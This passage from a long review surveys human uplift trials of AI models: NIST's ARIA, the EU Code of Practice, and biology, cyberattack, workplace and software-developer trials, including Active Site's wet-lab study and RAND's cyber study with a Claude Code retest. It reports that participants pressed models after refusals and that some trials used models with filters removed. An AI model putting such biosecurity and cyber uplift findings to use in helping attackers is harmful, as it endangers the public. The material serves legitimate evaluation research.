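ARIA has continued through both name changes. When NIST reorganised its consortium of outside organisations in May 2026 and dropped "safety" from the name, it kept a task group to support ARIA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists the consortium's new priorities as measurement, innovation and adoption, and ARIA fits easily under measurement. In September, NIST staff completed a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which is listed on NIST's *Search Publications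 by* page for one of its authors. NIST is therefore still developing the method, but it does not appear to have published a second round of testing with people.

### The European Union's list of methods

The EU has approached the subject through regulation. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, with methods suited to the model and the risk.

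The Code lists human uplift studies as one example of such a method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and others, but does not require them. A company could sign the Code and meet its commitments without recruiting any participants if its other methods were good enough for the risk. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, might eventually decide in a particular case that a claim about what novices can do needs a test on novices, but the Code contains no general rule to this effect.

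Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack, and loss of control. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories can choose how to study it, for example by running a persuasion experiment with thousands of people or by having one model try to persuade another that plays the part of a voter.

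In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance to the AI Office, in lots that included harmful manipulation and chemical and biological risks. The invitation is good evidence that the Office wanted evaluations in these areas, but much weaker evidence of spending on human trials, because a contractor could build tests that use only models. The AI Office does not appear to have published a study with recruited participants.

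### Singapore and the other institutes

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence. People from nine countries, working in nine languages, tried to draw culturally biased answers from language models, either in person or online. Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of the event, call it the first multilingual and multicultural exercise of its kind for Asia and the Pacific, but do not give the number of participants.

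Unlike in an uplift trial, the organisers recruited people for their cultural knowledge, because an insult or stereotype that is obvious to a speaker of one language may mean nothing to an engineer elsewhere. They used the results to build benchmarks that can run without human participants. The exercise produced better tests of models, but it did not measure how biased answers affect the people who read them.

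The institutes of Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea appear to have published no studies with recruited participants. Canada and Australia do contribute to the Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK institute. Reports in Japanese or Korean would be easy to miss, and an institute may pay for a study that appears under a university's name.

### How the bodies compare

| Body | Staff for research on people | People who took part | Main purpose |
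|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | A standing Human Influence team | Nearly 100,000, by Gausen's count | Effects on users, and misuse |
| NIST's ARIA programme | A small team that includes psychology and human-computer interaction | 457 enrolled; questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers | How applications perform in ordinary use |
| US institute | No such team in its published remit | None reported | National security and standards |
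| EU AI Office | Outside contractors sought | None reported | Supervision of companies |
| Singapore's media authority | Partnership with Humane Intelligence | No total in Kennedy and colleagues' account | Bias across languages and cultures |

The UK is clearly atypical. Its studies have had more than 200 times as many participants as enrolled in ARIA's red teaming. Most of them took part in a single online persuasion study, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, but no other institute in the network is known to have a permanent team for such experiments.

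The United States also separates two kinds of work that the UK institute does itself. NIST's ARIA staff study trust and everyday use, while the American institute tests for threats to national security. If the American institute begins to run uplift trials, it could do so without employing anyone who worked on ARIA.

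## Uplift trials in biology

Research on biological uplift began with exercises on paper. In 2023 RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND concluded in its final report that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. However, the models had their normal safeguards and sometimes refused to help.

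In January 2024, OpenAI published the results of a larger exercise with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. Each participant worked alone to find information for a defined misuse scenario, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics objected to a statistical correction that changed what counted as significant. Such corrections reduce false alarms when a study tests many outcomes, but they make it easier to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

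*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites both exercises as evidence that general-purpose models added little to what people could already do with the internet. The exercises tested only what people could find out or write down, and did not test the practical skill that laboratory work also requires.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested that skill directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest and longest of its kind. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model the work of building a virus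 from its genetic sequence. Active Site chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that together they would not produce anything dangerous.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the study's computers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants had to work out which methods and materials to use and could not ask anyone for technical help, even on an internet forum.

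The participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators with no part in the assessment or analysis collected the samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. Active Site preregistered the trial. Later, but before the researchers learned who was in which group, it deposited a detailed analysis plan, lowered the pass mark for one core task to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied, and replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. The timing makes it unlikely that the researchers chose the new pass mark or test to favour a particular result.

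The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. In the AI group 5.2 per cent of participants achieved it, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. The P value was 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 per cent of the time. Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
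|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on this task was wider and statistically significant, with success rates of 80 per cent in the AI group and 63 per cent in the other group. That result deserves less weight because attendance was partly the participants' choice and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes.

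The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that it helped at all. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for determining whether AI helps.

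### Why the result does not rule out uplift

Four of 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of 76 in the other group. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

Suppose that 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone and 22 per cent succeed with AI. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would have just under an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The measured gap would need to be about 11 percentage points to pass the usual test for significance, and it would vary by chance around the true gap of 15.4 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. If AI only doubled the success rate, to 13 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the effect nearly three times in four.

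These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is rough when successes are so rare. Active Site also used a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement and lowers the detectable rate to about 20 per cent. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is similar. They put the trial's power at 36 per cent if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate to about 12 per cent, and at 73 per cent if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent.

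The sample was large enough to detect the effect that Active Site expected. Based on pilot work, its simulations assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. A trial with about 75 people per group would detect that gap 90 per cent of the time. The tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than expected. To detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent with 80 per cent power, a trial would need about 320 people per group under the usual two-sided test.

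The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so these models are unlikely to have tripled novices' chance of finishing. It remains plausible that they gave a small or moderate benefit, or none.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12 per cent success with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

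Parry and colleagues conclude that AI was less useful than most respondents had expected. The respondents' forecast that 27 per cent of people would finish with AI was too high, but much of that error came from underestimating the tasks' difficulty. Their two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which lies within the trial's interval, so the trial did not show that they were wrong about AI's relative benefit.

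The institute also asked respondents to estimate the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, respondents gave a median risk of 0.7 per cent. They expected success with AI to reach only 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

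### The pilot at Los Alamos

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was far smaller. Ten employees with no experience of biological laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed every stage. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, randomly assigning ten people to the two groups would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time.

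Everyone who failed could try again. After two attempts, three people in the internet group and four in the AI group had completed the stages. A chemical test confirmed the protein for only two in the internet group and three in the AI group, a difference of one person. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed.

The observations are more useful than the counts. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, and they found its interface distracting. o1's written answers largely solved the problem of invented equipment, but some participants said the answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

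*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most of the comparison group can finish leaves no room to detect uplift. Active Site's experience shows that a trial also can't detect a moderate benefit if the task is so hard that almost nobody finishes it even with AI. Researchers can't be sure that a task is feasible with AI until they have run a substantial pilot.

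### Much larger gains on a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found a much larger effect in biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

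The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, which is still a large gain. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent.

In the study, ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without AI. Scale AI recorded progress every 30 minutes on tasks that could last up to 13 hours. Using the same people in both conditions for the written tasks removes differences in ability between groups, but those results come from only ten people,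 some of whom may have already known how to test language models.

The comparison with experts is also less impressive than it looks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the novices had ample time. The models alone also often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 per cent, and the best model alone scored 49 per cent.

### Why written tasks and bench work diverge

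Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference between these results and Active Site's can't be due to more advanced models.

Part of the explanation is that a model can complete a written task itself. About 80 per cent of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study got direct answers to key questions, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, someone with a correct answer still has to put it into practice. Laboratory work also has many stages, so one mistake can undo several days of progress.

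Bench work also relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Models can process photographs of an experiment, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image.

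Tacit knowledge can't fully explain these results. AI appeared to help most with growing cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill. It gave no advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in planning that people can do on a computer. The models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not tell. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. A fluent wrong answer sets a novice back more at the bench than in a quiz, because it can take days to discover the error.

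AI showed no benefit on one of Zhang and colleagues' own tasks, a long virology exercise. Participants scored about the same with AI (53 per cent) as without it (58 per cent). Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search for information, where AI would have helped most. The result is uncertain, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But it fits the view that much of the uplift on computer-based tasks comes from finding and selecting sources.

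### The UK institute's novice studies

The UK AI Security Institute has also found uplift in written biology tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions of those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The news site Transformer reported this as AI making a non-expert almost five times more likely to succeed. An odds ratio of 4.7 usually means a smaller change in probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written feasible instructions, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group at about 54 per cent, less than three times as many. Transformer also reported, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory.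 The institute verified a selection of AI-written instructions in a laboratory, but the 4.7 figure is based on the instructions participants wrote.

The institute has also studied novices in wet labs, where people handle biological or chemical materials. Transformer quotes its conclusion that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This shows uplift only if novices without AI do worse, and five people in Active Site's internet group also completed all the core tasks. The institute described its work with novices as behavioural research and said it hoped to publish more of the results. It said in *UK AI Security Institute's 5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders can't check a study without its group sizes,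 tasks and comparison rates.

### Whether to study novices or experts

Critics of novice trials argue that the trials test the wrong people, because more capable models are likely to help experts first. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and already has the practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, the critics say, the risk from experts may have been growing for years. They also note that members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who worked on biological weapons had graduate degrees, and that US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist.

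The usual reply is that there are many more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a vast scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people. Among 200,000 biologists with doctorates, the expected number would be 0.2. Novices' chance of success would have to be 1,500 times lower than experts' to cancel out this difference.

That may well be true. Most novices in the Active Site trial grew human cells, but fewer than one in five assembled DNA or produced the harmless virus, even with materials and equipment provided. The arithmetic also assumes that experts are no more likely than others to want to attack, and it leaves out people with partial training, such as biology graduates. The critics have the better argument about early warning, but the novice trials are still useful for judging how many more people could become capable of an attack, which is a separate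 part of the risk.

There is little evidence on experts. The experts in OpenAI's exercise gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but the gains were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps experienced biologists with dangerous laboratory skills.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published lessons from one of the Active Site trial's co-authors, who wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. These studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. To deal with this, researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and have half the experts use AI first. The weakness of this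 design is that experts who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task.

### How often to repeat the trials

Developers released four new frontier models during Active Site's trial, according to METR. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for a laboratory trial. The co-author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model still predict what people can do. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest using an occasional large trial to find where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points.

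METR's proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. After a worrying result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. The co-author also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because effective filters can take months to build.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use an additional model is cheap. Comparing how dangerous two models are would cost more, because each model would need its own group of participants, and even 76 people per group was too few to detect a moderate effect.

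### Who paid for the studies and who led them

| Study | Who paid | Who led it | Leaders' fields, judging by their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's planning exercise | RAND; any outside sponsor is unclear | Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest | Technology policy |
| OpenAI's planning exercise | OpenAI | Tejal Patwardhan and other OpenAI staff | AI development and evaluation |
| Active Site trial | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation | Joe Torres of Active Site and Luca Righetti of METR, as senior authors | Evaluation of AI in biology, and AI evaluation |
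| Los Alamos pilot | The laboratory's internal research fund and a national security fellowship; OpenAI gave access to its models | Ethan Romero-Severson, with three colleagues | Theoretical biology, biochemistry and national security AI |
| Computer-based study | No outside funder named | Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and Christina Knight of Scale AI | AI evaluation, with biosecurity partners |
| UK institute's novice studies | UK government | Institute staff, not named for each study | Not given for each study |

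None of the named leaders held a post in psychology, cognitive science or human factors. But a person's post is an imperfect guide to their training, so behavioural scientists may have worked on some of these studies. The UK AI Security Institute is the most likely to have involved them. It lists Summerfield, the cognitive neuroscientist among its research directors, as a contributor to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the report covers many subjects and the list does not show whether he worked on biology. Another contributor to the report, Alex Anwyl-Irvine, sat on the Active Site trial's advisory board.

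The Active Site researchers applied methods from behavioural and human-factors research to a specific threat. They asked participants about their effort and frustration using NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire from human-factors research, and recorded how participants searched and what they asked the models. These measures helped to show that novices with AI did not find the work less frustrating.

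The trial's main financial conflict of interest involves the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include companies that made the models under test, and staff from several of these companies helped with the study's design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the trial in advance and released the analysis code. These precautions make it much harder to manipulate the result, though they would not prevent a funder from influencing which questions researchers ask.

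More money would not necessarily go to behavioural scientists. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, and the co-author from METR thinks a shortage of talent, especially people who can manage such a complicated operation, holds back further trials more than cost does. When Active Site announced its results, it said it was hiring "scientists and operators".

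## Uplift trials in cyberattack and office work, and the limits of the design

The UK institute planned behavioural studies of cyberattack in its 2025 agenda, and it commissioned RAND to run a large one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of them leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other half worked without AI. Some participants were novices. Others had technical backgrounds, sometimes including cybersecurity, but were less skilled than professional attack researchers.

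RAND set exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. It used three attack chains, each a series of stages that make up a complete attack on a practice system.

Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most estimated effects of AI on completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more, and cite other studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

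The groups are small enough to call for caution. Suppose that half the participants were novices, with 39 people in each group, and that completion rose from 20 to 38 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the increase would run from about −2 to 38 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. With groups of that size, the 13-point difference in uplift would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

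Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They are also harder to interpret, because RAND could compare times only among people who finished, and those who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, they probably took longer than novices who would have finished anyway, so the 2.2 figure would understate how much AI sped up individual novices.

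The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI mainly keeps people motivated, companies will face attackers who try for longer, and RAND advises security teams to prepare for this. Completion rates can't separate the two explanations, so researchers would need to track participants' confidence and effort as they worked, or encourage some of the participants without AI.

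### Refusals and newer models

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is the right test of what an unskilled person could get from a public chatbot in late 2025, but it probably underestimates what the same person could do with a model that never refuses, such as one with its safeguards removed. Active Site's biology trial, which also found no clear effect on its main outcome, used models without the usual filters, so the two trials tested different things.

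The models' age is a bigger problem. RAND tested models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and published the results in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. People in the original trial had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. The new results reflect AI capabilities as of April 2026, so the trial was already a poor guide to current risk when RAND published it.

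The retest both used newer models and let the agent carry out commands itself, whereas people using a chatbot had to act on its advice. No novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges, but they accept that some non-technical people may find installing and running it daunting. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, so not every run began from scratch. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to account for such a large change.

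The practice systems had no one defending them, and AI may help defenders as well as attackers. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want tests with active defenders. Such tests would cost much more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

### The workplace pilot

The UK institute has also run this kind of trial where there was no threat of misuse. AISI's *AI and the future of work*, published in February 2026, describes a pilot with the government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The institute recruited 500 people through Prolific and gave some of them, chosen at random, a language model from early 2025. It called the resulting gains "uplift", although in 2024 it had tied that word to harmful tasks.

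AISI wanted results that would apply to many jobs, so it started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor classification that describes occupations by their activities. From each of O*NET's four categories, it chose the activity found in the most occupations, then designed a task that required no specialist knowledge. AI models graded the answers, and people checked a sample.

| Task | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
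|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | Not significant | −42% | +102% |
| All four tasks | +25% | Not significant | +61% |

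AISI suggests that planning showed no gain because it called for open-ended proposals, which AI handles less well than questions with definite answers. The overall figures give some reason to doubt this. Quality rose by 25 per cent across the four tasks, more than in either of the two tasks with a significant gain. Unless the tasks had very different numbers of participants, average quality on the other two must have risen by at least as much, but the results were too uncertain to be statistically significant. If each person did one task, each group had only about 60 people per task.

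The AI group's quality was 25 per cent higher and its points per minute were 61 per cent higher, so it must have taken roughly 22 per cent less time. The pilot was probably too small to distinguish that time difference from chance.

Grading may also have hidden a gain in planning. AISI measured agreement between human and AI graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.69 for planning and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the other tasks. Inconsistent marks make a real improvement harder to detect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns of an error in AI's favour, in which fluent or lengthy AI writing raises scores without improving the underlying work.

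AISI called the results preliminary and planned to test more work activities, along with AI agents working almost alone. By late October 2026, it had not posted results from these tests on its blog.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR studies programmers' productivity because faster programming could speed up the development of AI itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 developers, each paid $150 an hour. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, on software projects they knew well, having worked on them for five years on average. They predicted how long each job would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI for it.

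METR assigned tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI, so it could compare each developer with themselves. It also fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can inflate both counts by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller parts.

Becker and colleagues estimated that developers' average time across 246 tasks was 19 per cent longer with AI than without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

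To find out why, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, many of them specific to experts working on large, familiar projects with high standards. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects a beginner or someone starting a new project. The researchers also could not completely rule out an effect of the experiment itself.

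In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. It cut the developers' pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For new recruits the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

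METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had not allowed AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called this kind of trial "now unreliable".

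Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. AI would save 20 per cent of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial would show a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or about 7 per cent.

The first trial had some of this bias too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19 per cent slowdown may therefore be an overestimate, even for the tools of early 2025.

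The later data contain indirect evidence of the same bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 6 per cent overall, but by 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to withhold those tasks.

METR has considered running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to hold back tasks, but it would deter more of the people who refuse to give up AI, and it would have less statistical power.

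Surveys are cheaper than trials, which METR expects to become more expensive as the tasks people must do without AI take longer. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as making an elaborate chart their project hardly needs. A survey is still a weak substitute for a trial, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and the developers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

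### Three kinds of validity

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in July and August 2025. The interviewees' studies had a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies were about biology, and three were unlikely to be made public. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews are a poor guide to companies' private trials. Paskov and colleagues classified the problems they found by three kinds of validity.

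Internal validity is how well a trial shows that AI caused the difference between its groups. It is weaker if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, or if developers abandon the tasks they have to do without one. The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and keeping the groups apart. Some let participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty, so that researchers could exclude their data. But people who cheat may be unusually motivated or unusually stuck, so excluding them could make the groups less alike.

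A bonus for success encourages participants to try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people, settings and times. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. Cost can also keep researchers from recruiting the people they want to study. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

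Construct validity is whether the tasks, measures and comparison group represent what the researchers want to know about. In RAND's trial, an undefended practice system stood in for a real network. AISI measured points per minute, which makes a score of 10 in five minutes equal to 20 in ten, but few employers would consider them equal for a safety inspection. Misuse trials also tend to test one route to an attack, and AI may help with a different one. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution against using their biology result as a worst-case estimate.

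The interviewees proposed shared libraries of tasks, with subject experts judging beforehand how well each task represents the real activity. They also recommended measuring individual stages, not only final success. In RAND's trial, a single pass mark for the whole attack would have hidden the novices' early gains.

Paskov and colleagues leave out a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity, because their interviewees' concerns did not involve statistical estimation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes it. The RAND trial and the workplace pilot support including it, because both had too few people in each subgroup to measure moderate effects precisely.

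### Models, baselines and users that change

The treatment can change during a trial without anyone telling the researchers. Of the nine problems in the interview study, this was the only one that Paskov and colleagues considered to have little or no precedent in other fields. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison is still fair, but the researchers are measuring a changing product. If some people finish before the update and others start after it, members of the same group receive different treatments.

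The proposed remedy depends on developers agreeing to keep a fixed version of the model available throughout the study and to label versions clearly. Doing so makes the trial easier to repeat but doesn't keep its findings from going out of date, as RAND's retest with newer models showed.

Baselines also change over time. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control group, which is the comparison within one trial, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results between trials or over time. If the baseline is always the previous model, a large total change can look like a series of small ones. For example, five successive models that each add 4 percentage points to novices' success would add 20 points in all. A permanent baseline of internet access without AI would reveal the total, but it would gradually stop resembling the resources people actually have. Researchers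 who can afford an extra group can report both comparisons.

Users' skill with AI varies and grows over time. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial with beginners might therefore give false reassurance about a model that will stay in use for years. The interviewees recommended testing participants' AI skills, balancing the groups by skill, and giving introductory training. Training makes participants less typical of current users, though it may bring them closer to the skill level users will have in a year.

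Expectations also affect results. In a drug trial, a placebo can conceal who received the treatment, but people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who expects AI to help may persist longer, which could explain some of the early gains in RAND's trial. This effect distorts estimates of the model's technical ability, but estimates of the danger from real attackers should include it, because attackers will also know that they have AI.

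### The expertise these problems require

| Problem | Expertise mainly needed |
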